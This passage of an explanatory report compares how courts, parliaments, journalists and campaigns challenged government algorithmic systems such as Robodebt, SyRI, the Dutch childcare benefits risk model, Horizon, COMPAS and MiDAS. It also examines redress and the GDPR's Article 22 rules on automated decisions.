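The defenders struggled to find qualified experts who were willing to help, and their offices had little money to pay them. They found that judges and jurors tended to accept the software's results uncritically. Some defenders persuaded a judge to let them examine a program closely, but the prosecutors and the software company then withdrew the evidence. This may well have helped the client, but the program went unexamined and could still be used in the next case. Centrelink had protected income averaging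 in much the same way by cancelling debts.

Many public defenders have no time for such an investigation. Jin and Salehi cite a national study which found that almost three-quarters of county public defender offices exceeded the recommended maximum caseload. They also cite a 2019 report that some lawyers in New Orleans had, until recently, handled so many minor cases that they had about seven minutes for each client.

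## What did press, parliaments and campaigns achieve that courts did not?

Journalists, members of parliament and campaigners have helped people who never sued, and even people the courts had turned away. Dutch parents lost childcare benefits under a rule that judges upheld for about eight years, until a lawyer, reporters and a few politicians exposed how the tax office had treated them. In Britain, appeal courts had overturned fewer than 100 convictions that rested on faulty accounting software. Parliament then quashed hundreds more, less than five months after a television drama about the cases.

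Public pressure is less dependable than a court order because nobody has to obey it. It worked within days against England's exam-grading model, but Robodebt continued through almost three years of heavy criticism.

### Why results day moved ministers and debt letters did not

| | Exam grades | Robodebt | SyRI | Loomis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | Pupils behind about 280,000 lowered A-level grades | About 433,000 | Unknown; 1,263 addresses flagged in Rotterdam | One defendant |
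| When the harm came | On one morning | One letter at a time, over four years | Out of sight, project by project | At one sentencing hearing |
| How easily people could show it | By comparing two grades | With payslips, if they still had them | Hardly at all, since nobody told them | Not without the formula |
| Likely public sympathy | High | Mixed | Mixed | Low |
| Deadline | University places and GCSE results, within days | None until a court hearing in December 2019 | None | None |

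The row on sympathy is a judgement, not a measurement.

Timing probably mattered more than the number of people affected. Pupils whose A-level grades were lowered got their results on the same morning and were protesting within days. Robodebt reached more people, but they each received a letter at home, so online campaigners such as #NotMyDebt first had to bring them together.

Sympathy also made a difference. Few people would blame an 18-year-old for a grade lowered by a formula, but a benefit recipient with a debt notice first had to persuade others that she hadn't cheated. Loomis had pleaded guilty in a case that began with a drive-by shooting, and he could not show that his score was wrong.

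But the deadline may have been decisive, and a lawsuit can set one when a campaign has none. English ministers could not wait for the anger to pass, because universities were filling their places. Australian ministers waited until Deanna Amato's lawsuit set a date by which they had to defend income averaging or concede.

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) found 61 government systems that agencies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled, paused or banned in advance. Officials' or politicians' doubts about effectiveness played a part in 31 cases, criticism or protest by civil society in 26, critical reporting in 24 and legal action in 19. Many cases had several causes. Nine of the 19 legal actions were city council bans on facial recognition or predictive policing that followed years of campaigning, so at most ten involved anything like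 a lawsuit.

These figures suggest that publicity contributes to cancellations at least as often as litigation does. They can't show how often publicity fails, because the study left out systems that survived. Some of its examples also came from searches of media reports, which favours systems that journalists had already noticed.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Since 2005 the Dutch tax office has paid parents an income-related benefit towards the cost of childcare. Parents must pay part of the cost themselves. In 2009 the tax office asked the government's lawyer whether it could cancel the whole benefit if a parent had not paid that share. He called this "arguable" but recommended judging each case on its merits, and thought the office could award part of the benefit instead.

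The tax office chose the strict option, according to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a House of Representatives inquiry. The office later applied the same rule to administrative errors such as a missing signature. Parents had to repay a whole year's benefit that they had already spent on childcare.

The judicial division of the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted this "all or nothing" rule from 2011. As late as 2018 it held that a parent had no right to the benefit because €190 of a €17,062 childcare bill, about 1%, remained unpaid.

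Officials made the rule harsher in practice. From 2013 a special team investigated childcare agencies for fraud, and the tax office stopped payments to all of an agency's clients before checking each client individually. Managers said 80% of these parents were in the wrong and 20% were innocent, but they had no data to support this.

The tax office also denied affordable repayment plans to parents it considered malicious or grossly negligent. They had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, and the office could seize their cars or force the sale of their homes if they failed to do so. It labelled some 25,000 to 35,000 people this way between 2012 and 2019. The government later checked a random sample and found that 94% of the labels in it were unjustified by the standards of 2020.

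The risk-classification model helped officials choose which applications to check by hand. It scored applications by their risk of inaccuracy, as Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains. It was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality had been discriminatory from at least March 2016 to October 2018.

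Amnesty International's press statement *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) attributes tens of thousands of false accusations to this model, which probably puts too much blame on the software. The all-or-nothing rule could ruin any parent with an error in her paperwork, however officials had come across her file. The parents whose case exposed the scandal came under suspicion because they all used the same childminding agency. The model still influenced who suffered, since it helped decide whose paperwork officials checked most closely.

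### How the parents' case became public

The agency belonged to the husband of Eva González Pérez, a legal aid lawyer in Helmond. In 2014 he showed her letters that stopped his clients' benefits without giving a reason. She told the Dutch legal magazine Advocatie in 2021 that she won her first case in November 2015, but that the tax office kept litigating and asking other parents for proof.

In March 2017 the Council of State ruled that the office had stopped the payments unlawfully. González Pérez thought this would settle the matter. Sandra Palmen, an adviser inside the tax office, recommended compensation the same month, but managers rejected her advice and continued to investigate parents one by one. Centrelink had responded similarly to tribunal rulings on Robodebt.

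González Pérez then contacted Pieter Omtzigt, a Christian Democrat member of parliament, who replied within ten minutes. Omtzigt asked his first parliamentary questions in July 2017. In August the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families and recommended compensating them. A month later the responsible junior minister, Eric Wiebes, told parliament there was no evidence that the parents had suffered unnecessarily, an answer he later called "idiotic".

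Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws followed up Omtzigt's questions. On 28 May 2019 they asked the finance ministry whether there had been any fraud at the childminding agency, and when officials had first received signs of it. To answer, officials drew up a timeline and discovered that the tax office had wrongly said it received warnings about the agency in 2013. On 4 June they told Menno Snel, who had succeeded Wiebes, that the parents had been right.

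The journalists got in a week what a court victory had not produced in two years, largely because they asked what reason officials had to suspect the parents. The Council of State had ruled on how the tax office stopped the payments, and officials could accept that ruling while still believing their suspicions were justified.

Parliament had powers that reporters lack. Snel had agreed in the summer of 2019 that forced debt collection could continue in similar cases, but he suspended it in November because the House of Representatives insisted. In 2020 the parliamentary inquiry questioned ministers under oath. The government had withheld the most important parts of Palmen's memo from members of parliament, and it released the full memo only after the inquiry committee read out her legal advice at a public hearing. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, about a month after the inquiry published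 its report.

What press, parliaments and campaigns achieved depended on a few stubborn people. Dutch News' *Ministers face fresh accusations of misleading MPs over child benefit scandal* (2021) cites an RTL report that finance minister Wopke Hoekstra said ministers had tried to make Pieter Omtzigt, an MP from Hoekstra's own party, "see reason".

The government expected several thousand victims but eventually compensated 44,000 people, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). As the headline indicates, the true number of victims is disputed. The worst harm was the removal of children from their homes. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) says that social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents.

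### Why the judges took so long

The Council of State (Raad van State) examined its own part in the scandal and apologised. Its review, *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), concludes that the Council could and should have dropped the all-or-nothing rule earlier. Lower-court judges in Rotterdam had already begun taking the size of a parent's error into account, and wrote to the Council to explain why. The Council's judges discussed the letter in 2014 but never answered it.

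The judges also knew little about how the tax office collected debts, which was a matter for a different court. When they asked what repayment would mean for a family, the office's representatives said parents could get a payment plan unless they had been malicious or grossly negligent. In practice, the office rejected about two-thirds of requests for personal payment plans on that ground.

As the judges grew uneasy, they steered more parents towards settlements. This often gave the family an acceptable result, but in the review's assessment it also kept the court from changing the rule for everyone.

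The Council of State finally abandoned the rule on 23 October 2019, two weeks after ministers had decided to work out a more proportionate system. It cited reports by the Ombudsman and a government advisory council on the financial trouble that strict laws caused families. Outside investigators thus influenced the court itself, by giving it information it had not learned from its own case files.

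### A television drama and the Horizon convictions

The Post Office Horizon affair concerned computer evidence in criminal prosecutions, not automated decisions. Horizon, made by Fujitsu, was the accounting software in British post office branches. It showed cash shortfalls that did not exist, and prosecutors used them as evidence against the subpostmasters who ran the branches. Courts convicted more than 700 people over almost 20 years, according to Lane's *The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill will do little*. The Post Office denied throughout that the system was faulty or that anyone could alter its records remotely.

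Alan Bates and other subpostmasters formed a campaign group in 2009 and later sued the Post Office. In 2019 the High Court rejected its denials. The campaigners needed this finding, but it came in a civil case and did not itself overturn any convictions.

Each convicted person still had to go through an appeal court. The Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, referred 77 convictions to the appeal courts, and its *Post Office Horizon cases* reports that they overturned 69. The Court of Appeal was willing to quash convictions even where people had pleaded guilty. It recognised that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems, and that many subpostmasters may have felt they had no real alternative. By then, the law was less of an obstacle than the appeal process, which dealt with one person at a time and only with those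 who came forward.

ITV broadcast *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* over four days from 1 January 2024. On 10 January the prime minister announced legislation to clear everyone convicted because of Horizon. The UK Parliament's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024* took effect on 24 May. Section 1 quashes every conviction the act covers, and most people did not have to apply. Officials had to find them, starting from 944 records of possible convictions in England and Wales, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Quashed convictions management information* (2025). Forty of those records contained too little information to trace the conviction. A separate Scottish act cleared 64 people, according to the Scottish Government.

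The High Court had ruled more than four years before the drama was shown, so the drama gave ministers no new legal reason to act. But it showed viewers within a few evenings what had happened to people separately over two decades. The public saw the harm all at once, much as it had when students received their grades on results day. The judgment still mattered, because without it ministers would have found it hard to justify clearing hundreds of people at once.

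Parliament could also accept the risk of clearing guilty people, which an appeal court could not. The Act cleared people without individual review of their cases, so some of them may have stolen money. *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act becomes law*, an article on the Post Office Scandal website, defends taking this risk on the principle that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be convicted.

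### What lawyers and campaigners need from each other

Campaigners need lawyers to turn a complaint into something officials have to answer. When González Pérez approached Omtzigt, she had a ruling that the tax office had broken the law, and clients whose files showed how. Without the ruling and the files, Omtzigt would only have been passing on complaints from parents whom the government regarded as fraudsters.

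Lawyers often need documents they can't get in court. González Pérez says tax office staff followed an internal instruction to leave papers out of the files they sent to judges. She eventually got the missing papers from an official who disagreed with the practice. Her allies in parliament and the press kept asking for other documents.

Challengers also need money. González Pérez complained that parents could not even get a legal aid lawyer for their initial objections to the tax office. In England, Curtis Parfitt-Ford and Foxglove raised money for his legal costs from thousands of donors, according to SMK, a charity that supports campaigners. Parfitt-Ford wrote in *We did it!* (2020) that Foxglove worked for free. Few benefit recipients could expect to raise money so quickly.

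Publicity also brings clients, sometimes more than a small firm can take. By 2021, González Pérez was getting ten to twenty calls a day from people asking for help, and the Dutch Legal Aid Board had assembled a pool of 220 lawyers for them.

It is hard to say whose contribution mattered most. In Utrecht University's *Searching for the truth together*, González Pérez says the scandal would never have come out without two journalists and two members of parliament, Omtzigt and Renske Leijten. Pieter Klein, one of the journalists, says the same of González Pérez. Because each credits someone else, their accounts are easier to believe than the competing claims about who defeated the exam algorithm.

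Even after a scandal becomes public, courts still have to decide some of what the government owes. In late 2026 The Hague District Court held the Dutch State liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) raised the ruling with the government in parliament in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

### Does pressure favour the popular and the organised?

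The main objection to relying on public pressure is that it helps people the public already likes and can hurt those it doesn't. The Dutch scandal is good evidence of this, because public anger helped cause it. In 2013 the media reported that a Bulgarian gang had claimed Dutch housing and healthcare benefits using false addresses. Members of parliament demanded tougher enforcement. The tax office got €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it recouped the money every year by reducing incorrect awards. A few members later asked for an investigation into how harshly the tax office was reclaiming childcare benefits, but the House voted against it.

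Pressure in the parents' favour may have caused mistakes as well. NL Times reports that sources told the newspaper *NRC* that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 people compensated had not been victims. The sources said senior officials and politicians ignored warnings about this because they feared being accused of treating citizens unfairly again. The ministry did not explicitly deny it, but said it could not establish a number without reassessing every file. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that ignoring the warnings helped delay support for the real victims.

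The count by Redden and colleagues gives the objection some support. Of the 61 cancelled systems, 32 were in policing and justice. About half of those 32 involved facial recognition, which can affect anyone who walks past a camera, so their cancellation may not show that unpopular people can win. Another 12 systems detected welfare fraud, so campaigns for less popular groups do sometimes succeed. The study can't show whether they succeed less often.

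Popularity and organisation are not always enough, either. The subpostmasters had both, but they won a general exoneration only 15 years after founding their group. Loomis lost in court and had no popular support or organised campaign to turn to. A drama about defendants with high risk scores would probably not have persuaded a government to clear them all, and it is hard to see what else could have made up for his defeat.

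Courts are supposed to protect people in that position because judges do not need public approval, but the public mood can still influence them. When the Raad van State asked its judges why they had accepted the all-or-nothing rule, they said the political debate about benefit fraud had played a part.

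## Did the systems stay gone, and were people repaid?

Income averaging, SyRI and the exam-grading model have not come back in their old forms, but related practices have. Dutch agencies went on profiling poor neighbourhoods after the SyRI ruling, and Australia's Parliament retrospectively approved a different way of spreading out people's income. Wisconsin never stopped using COMPAS. English pupils got better grades within days, while some Robodebt victims will wait until at least mid-2028 for compensation.

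### COMPAS in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's corrections staff completed 29,181 COMPAS assessments in the year to June 2025, according to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report* (2025). The department spent about $1.16 million that year on the software suite that includes COMPAS. Staff use the scores to choose prisoners' programmes, decide how closely to supervise people in the community, and decide how to respond when someone breaks the terms of supervision. The *Loomis* ruling did not restrict these uses.

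Staff also use the suite for presentence investigations, which is how Loomis's scores reached Judge Horne. The ruling still lets them attach scores to the presentence reports. But the department's total covers assessments at every stage, so it does not show how many reach a sentencing judge.

One of the five cautions was that nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin. *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism* (Loudermilk Bhatia, 2024), an undergraduate thesis, has since supplied a little of the missing evidence. It uses the department's data to compare risk levels, sentences and returns to prison. People rated high risk were more likely on average to return to prison than those rated medium or low, so the tool seems to rank people in roughly the right order.

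Higher-risk people did not get longer sentences on average, and low-risk people tended to spend longer in prison. Loudermilk Bhatia concluded that judges depart from the scores. They may have good reason to, since someone who has committed a very serious crime can get a long sentence even if they are unlikely to reoffend. Average sentence lengths also cannot show whether a high score led a judge to choose prison over probation, as Loomis believed it had in his case.

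The thesis recommends rigorous outside validation and rules encouraging judges to explain how they reach a sentence. Wisconsin's Supreme Court had already told judges in 2016 to explain which other factors supported the sentence, but there is little public evidence of whether they do. Iowa's highest court let a sentence stand in a similar case, *State v. Guise*, in 2018.

### Profiling after SyRI

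The Dutch government gave up SyRI readily. In April 2020 Tamara van Ark, the junior minister for social affairs, told parliament that no SyRI projects were running and that nobody had applied for one in some time. In her letter, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020), she wrote that one reason she decided not to appeal was that the system had not proved itself.

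Van Ark wanted to develop a replacement with better privacy safeguards and planned to consult the agencies that had used SyRI. In the meantime, agencies would continue their other risk-based checks and their joint projects under the LSI, a national steering group for teams that investigate fraud.

The SyRI ruling made some other agencies more cautious. Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory* reports that the Dutch employment agency began reviewing its own fraud systems in response, and that many municipal councils questioned the legality of similar local tools. The tax office also stopped using a fraud-detection system, but only after the data protection authority had investigated it, so the ruling may not have been the reason.

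Journalists later found that agencies were still profiling poor neighbourhoods. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* describes how reporters asked Utrecht whether it used algorithms to predict welfare fraud. The city did so in Overvecht, a low-income neighbourhood, together with the tax, benefit and employment agencies, but not citywide. Working with the Dutch programme Argos, the reporters found that LSI projects had singled out dozens of other poor neighbourhoods in the same way.

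The risk indicators included having a partner in another country and, for single mothers, giving birth while already receiving benefits. Agencies also analysed residents' debts, bank accounts, and water and electricity use. The benefits authorities looked for suspicious addresses using the same risk model that had helped select parents in the childcare benefits scandal. In Zaandam, officials targeted a single apartment building. A mother of three who lived there said investigators had gone through the family's laundry and asked whether her husband was having an affair.

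Lawyers and members of the coalition that had defeated SyRI concluded that the government was still using a slightly adapted version of it. The government had some basis for continuing, because the court had left its general power to share data in place and van Ark had told parliament that the LSI projects would go on. But the judges had objected to officials combining residents' records in ways outsiders could not check, and the same objection applied to these projects. Carola Schouten, then the social affairs minister, announced an external review of the LSI's methods.

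### The law that critics called "Super SyRI"

The Dutch government was also preparing a wider law on data sharing, the Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden (WGS), or Data Processing by Partnerships Act. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 17 December 2020. Privacy First points out that the childcare benefits inquiry published its report the same day.

The SyRI claimants and their allies urged the Senate to reject a bill they called "Super SyRI". In a 2022 appeal, Privacy First's *Civil rights coalition*, they objected that public bodies and private companies could exchange suspicions and blacklists as well as facts, and that ministers could create new partnerships in urgent cases and ask parliament only afterwards. Aleid Wolfsen, the head of the data protection authority, said the bill went further than SyRI and still opposed it after the government amended it, according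 to the Dutch technology magazine Computable.

The act that eventually passed is narrower than the nickname suggests. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024), it was due to take effect on 1 March 2025 and covers only four existing partnerships. Three deal with organised crime, financial crime and hidden assets. The fourth brings together care services and the authorities in complicated cases such as domestic violence. None is a general programme for finding benefit fraud. A companion act, the Staatsblad's *Wijziging van de Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024), gives parliament a role when the government wants to add partnerships.

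Several safeguards in the main act, published in the official gazette as the Staatsblad's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024), correspond to faults the judges had found in SyRI:

- Partnerships that analyse data automatically must explain their patterns and indicators, or other underlying logic, to the public (Article 1.9).
- They may not use algorithms whose results nobody can trace and check (also Article 1.9).
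- They must commission regular privacy audits and send the results to the data protection authority (Article 1.10).

Other safeguards are weaker. A person must review an automated result before the partnership passes it on, but the reviewer checks whether the partnership produced the result carefully, not whether the suspicion is true. Each partnership's members appoint the committee that advises on whether their data processing is lawful. The Hague judges had given little weight to SyRI's steering group partly because its members had an interest in catching fraud. Partnerships can generally keep personal data for up to five years, compared with two years on SyRI's register.

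A repeat of the SyRI case would therefore be harder to win, because the State could point to safeguards that the SyRI legislation lacked. But challengers would know more about what they were challenging, and they could sue a partnership for breaking the act if it did not explain its indicators.

### Refunds, interest and compensation for Robodebt

The Australian government began refunding Robodebt payments in 2020. The class action led by Katherine Prygodicz, whom Centrelink had twice pursued for more than A$14,000, then sought money for the harm. Its first settlement, of A$112 million, gave people little for that harm. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, the money was interest for certain members of the class and also had to cover legal costs. The government promised not to pursue invalid debts and consented to declarations that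 some of its decisions were invalid.

Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. He called Robodebt a "shameful chapter" and said it should have been obvious to the government that many benefit recipients did not earn a steady income, as The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021) reports. But he was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, and said a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. He gave the 680 people who had objected a chance to opt out.

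The royal commission then uncovered evidence that Murphy had not seen, including the early legal warnings and the officials' efforts to mislead the Ombudsman. In September 2024 Gordon Legal, the firm that had negotiated the settlement, appealed against it in a case called *Knox*. The applicants now also alleged misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials had harmed people by knowingly or recklessly misusing their powers.

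A year later, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Attorney-General Rowland said in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that this could be the largest class action settlement in Australian history. Legal costs of A$13.5 million and up to A$60 million for administration brought the total to as much as A$548.5 million. The compensation was more than four times the 2021 settlement. Without the royal commission's evidence, the people affected would probably have received hundreds of millions of dollars less.

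Justice Jonathan Beach approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that he criticised officials for being insulated from the consequences of their actions, and thanked two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices. About 125,000 people had registered, which works out to an average of A$3,800 each. The class representatives will receive A$20,000 to A$25,000 each for several years of inconvenience.

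Most of the roughly 450,000 people thought to have been affected will get nothing from this settlement. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) told class members they had to register by 6 March 2026 to claim. Late registration closed in May. Officials sent the notices by post, email, text message or the government's online inbox. Deanna Amato had missed Centrelink's letters because she had moved house, and others could easily have missed these notices in the same way.

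According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people could choose between a fixed payment, expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and an individual assessment, with payments expected to start in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began. The litigation has not quite finished. In August 2026 the class action's funder appealed over its own payout, according to Caulfield (2026), in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

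A lump sum could also have reduced some people's benefits. The government proposed a law to exempt the compensation from tax and income tests (AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*), and Parliament passed it in a week (OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026)). But people on benefits must still tell Centrelink about changes to their bank balance or assets, which can affect their payments.

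### Holding officials responsible and changing the law

Victims have had less success holding individual officials responsible. In June 2024 the National Anti-Corruption Commission declined to investigate the six people the royal commission had referred. It reversed that decision in February 2025, after its inspector criticised how its head, Paul Brereton, had handled a conflict of interest. The investigation led to two findings of serious corrupt conduct but no referral to prosecutors.

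Centrelink has not gone back to raising debts from averaged tax data alone, but it had long used another doubtful method called income apportionment. Payslips often cover different dates from Centrelink's benefit fortnights, so until December 2020 officials spread the pay on each payslip evenly over the days it covered. Someone who worked only in the first week of a two-week pay period could therefore appear to have earned money in the second week, which might fall in a different benefit fortnight.

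The errors were usually smaller than Robodebt's because a payslip covers weeks, not a year. But the legislation at the time did not authorise apportionment as officials used it. In 2025 Parliament retrospectively made the method lawful and provided for payments of up to A$600 to people with affected debts. The government then did not have to recalculate a huge number of old debts, many of which lacked the necessary payslips. People with these debts also could no longer argue, as Amato had successfully, that the method had no legal authority.

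The royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, including clear public explanations and independent monitoring. The Attorney-General's Department opened a consultation on such a framework in November 2024.

### Damages in Michigan

People falsely accused by a similar American system waited more than eight years for a court to approve their compensation. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared benefit claims with employers' records and sent people questions about any differences, often through online accounts they no longer used. If they did not answer in time, the software could find them guilty of fraud without an official reviewing the case.

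MiDAS also sometimes spread three months' earnings evenly over the weeks, so it could make Robodebt's mistake on a smaller scale. Its penalties were much harsher than Robodebt's. The agency could demand the supposed overpayment plus four times that amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency stopped these fully automated fraud findings in August 2015. It later reviewed 22,427 of them and reversed 93%. A reversal meant that the accusation of fraud, which had triggered the penalty, did not stand, but the agency may still have paid the person incorrectly. By 2017 the agency had refunded about $21 million.

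Refunds did not compensate people for what had happened to them while they were without the money. Grant Bauserman and others filed a class action in September 2015. The state argued that they had sued too late and that people could not claim damages from it for a breach of the Michigan constitution. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the first argument in 2019 and the second, by four votes to three, in July 2022. Three months later the state agreed to a $20 million settlement, and a court gave it final approval in January 2024.

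The parties spent almost seven years arguing over whether the case could go ahead, although the agency's own review had shown that most of the automated accusations were wrong.

### Grades and university places in England

English pupils got their improved A-level grades within a week of the original results, but some universities had already filled their places. The government lifted its limits on student numbers, including those for medicine, and universities agreed to admit everyone who now met the conditions of their offer, though some pupils had to wait until the following year.

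The change did not help pupils whose teachers had underrated them. They could sit an exam in the autumn, but disagreeing with their teachers' judgement was not in itself grounds for appeal.

In January 2021 the government again cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. Gavin Williamson, still education secretary, told MPs that this time he would trust "teachers rather than algorithms". Teachers based grades on pupils' work, including essays and tests. Pupils who thought a grade unreasonable could ask the school to check it for errors and then appeal to the exam board, which could consider the teachers' academic judgement.

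Grades rose again in 2021, when 44.3% of A-level grades in England were A or A*, compared with 25.2% in 2019, according to Ofqual's results. The share was about 70% at private schools and 39% at comprehensives, a gap of roughly 31 percentage points, compared with 27 under the abandoned model. The pupils were different each year, and the pandemic had disrupted some schools more than others, but the figures support Ofqual's claim that private schools would gain even more without the model.

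Exams returned in 2022, and Ofqual brought grades down over two years. By 2023, 26.5% of grades were A or A*. Exam boards still use statistics to set grade boundaries, as they did before the pandemic, but a pupil's own answers determine whether she reaches them.

### How far each challenge got

| | Correction | Restriction | Stopping | Restoration | Non-return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loomis | No | Yes, but judges can easily comply | No | No | No, since COMPAS never went away |
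| SyRI | No individual decision before the court | Went straight to a stop | Yes, 2020 | No | Partly: similar profiling continued |
| Robodebt | Yes, one debt at a time | No real limit before the stop | Yes, 2019 | Refunds from 2020, interest in 2022, compensation due from late 2026 | Yes for averaging, but Parliament validated apportionment |
| Exam grades | Yes, for everyone at once | Went straight to a stop | Yes, 2020 | Yes, though some university places came a year late | Yes |
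| MiDAS | Yes, after the agency's review | Yes: the software stayed but could no longer find fraud alone | Yes for fully automated fraud findings, 2015 | Refunds by 2017, damages approved in 2024 | Mostly: the agency kept the software for other work |

Redress was easiest where the government could tell exactly what it had taken from people. Robodebt and MiDAS had billed people, so officials could calculate the refunds from their own records. Exam boards already had the schools' grades and could use them to replace the model's. SyRI left people under suspicion, often without their knowledge, and there was no money to return. A resident whom SyRI had wrongly flagged would have struggled to show how the flag had harmed her.

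## Does a human signature put a decision out of reach?

Wisconsin still uses COMPAS partly because a judge, not the software, sentenced Eric Loomis. An official's signature can exempt a decision from the European rules on automated decisions, which apply only where no person played a meaningful part, but it does not fix other legal faults. Robodebt's income averaging would still have been unlawful if an officer had signed every demand, because the Social Security Act did not let anyone establish a debt from an averaged figure alone.

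### Why agencies say that a person decides

Legislation usually gives a power to a particular official or body. Unless the law allows delegation, that official or body must decide, and a court may find the decision unlawful if it believes a computer made it, as Solicitors Journal's *AI and public law* explains. Agencies therefore have a legal reason to name a human decision-maker, besides wanting to avoid the rules on automated decisions.

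Human involvement affected the four main cases very differently. The courts let Loomis's sentence stand largely because Judge Horne said he would have imposed it without the score. In the SyRI case, the State pointed to the analysts who checked the software's hits, but their method was also secret, so the court gave the check little weight. Ofqual could have argued that its grading process was not fully automated, because teachers ranked the pupils whose grades the exam model set. Robodebt's designers removed most of the checks that officers had once made on each file, and the scheme issued debts based on errors those officers might have caught.

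### Article 22 and its exceptions

The requirement for a human decision is older than the GDPR. A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing a decision that assessed someone's behaviour solely on automated processing, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*. An EU directive generalised the rule in 1995, and the GDPR kept it as Article 22. The French law would not have helped Loomis, because Horne also discussed Loomis's record and the seriousness of the crime.

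Article 22 has three conditions. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing can include profiling, which is the use of personal data to evaluate people or predict what they will do.

The GDPR allows such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

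Governments benefit most from the exception for decisions authorised by law, because a parliament can pass the law they need. The GDPR's preamble gives monitoring fraud and tax evasion as an example. But the authorising law must require precautions such as sound statistical methods and steps to prevent discrimination, and it can't override the GDPR's basic principles.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any human involvement exempted a decision, an agency could avoid the rule by having someone approve each one without reviewing it. According to Rijo, Europe's data protection authorities advised in 2017 that the involvement had to be more than a "token review".

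### When the score is the decision

An official may also have real authority and still follow the software nearly every time. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with that situation in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the *SCHUFA* case.

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores. After a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy and would not reveal which factors it used or how it weighed them. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. A German court asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

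The judges held that a credit score could be a decision, reading the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" (paragraph 48). A score that plays a "determining role" in granting credit therefore counts as a decision in itself (paragraph 50), even if a person at the bank signs the refusal.

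The CJEU wanted to close a gap. If the bank alone had counted as the decision-maker, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its method, and the bank could not have explained it because it did not know how it worked. Loomis had faced a similar problem, because Northpointe knew how COMPAS worked but the judge who sentenced him did not.

The ruling depends heavily on evidence about what clients did with the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If banks had lent to a third of the people with poor scores, SCHUFA might have won. Chief Justice Roggensack raised a similar question in *Loomis* about the difference between considering a score and relying on it, but the CJEU looked at a pattern across many applications instead of one official's account of his own reasoning. Such a pattern is better evidence, although it might not have helped Loomis. In later Wisconsin data, people with higher scores did not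 get longer sentences on average, which suggests that judges there follow COMPAS much less closely than German banks followed SCHUFA's scores.

### SyRI and the exam grades under the same test

The Hague District Court left the Article 22 question open in 2020, almost four years before *SCHUFA*. The claimants had argued that merely removing false positives was not meaningful human intervention. The State denied making automated decisions and said that, if it did, it met the conditions for an exception.

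A SyRI risk report would satisfy the condition about effects, since the court found that it significantly affected a person's private life. Whether the report rested solely on automated processing depends on what the analysts did. The equivalent of "almost all cases" would be the share of the software's hits that analysts passed on as risk reports. If they passed on nearly all of them, a hit would resemble a SCHUFA score, but if they discarded half, the State could reasonably argue that the analysts had decided. The analysts saw only people the software had flagged, so they could remove suspects from the list but not add anyone it had missed.

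Even if the reports were automated decisions, the State could have argued that the SyRI legislation authorised them. But the exception for decisions authorised by law requires suitable safeguards, and the court found the safeguards in this legislation too weak for Article 8 of the human rights convention, so the State would probably have lost on this point as well.

The exam model fits Article 22 more easily. A grade that decides whether someone gets a university place has a significant effect. Ofqual's best answer would have been that teachers supplied the rankings. But earlier guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, states that a process may still be solely automated if a person only enters the data. The process falls outside Article 22 if someone weighs up the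 result before applying it.

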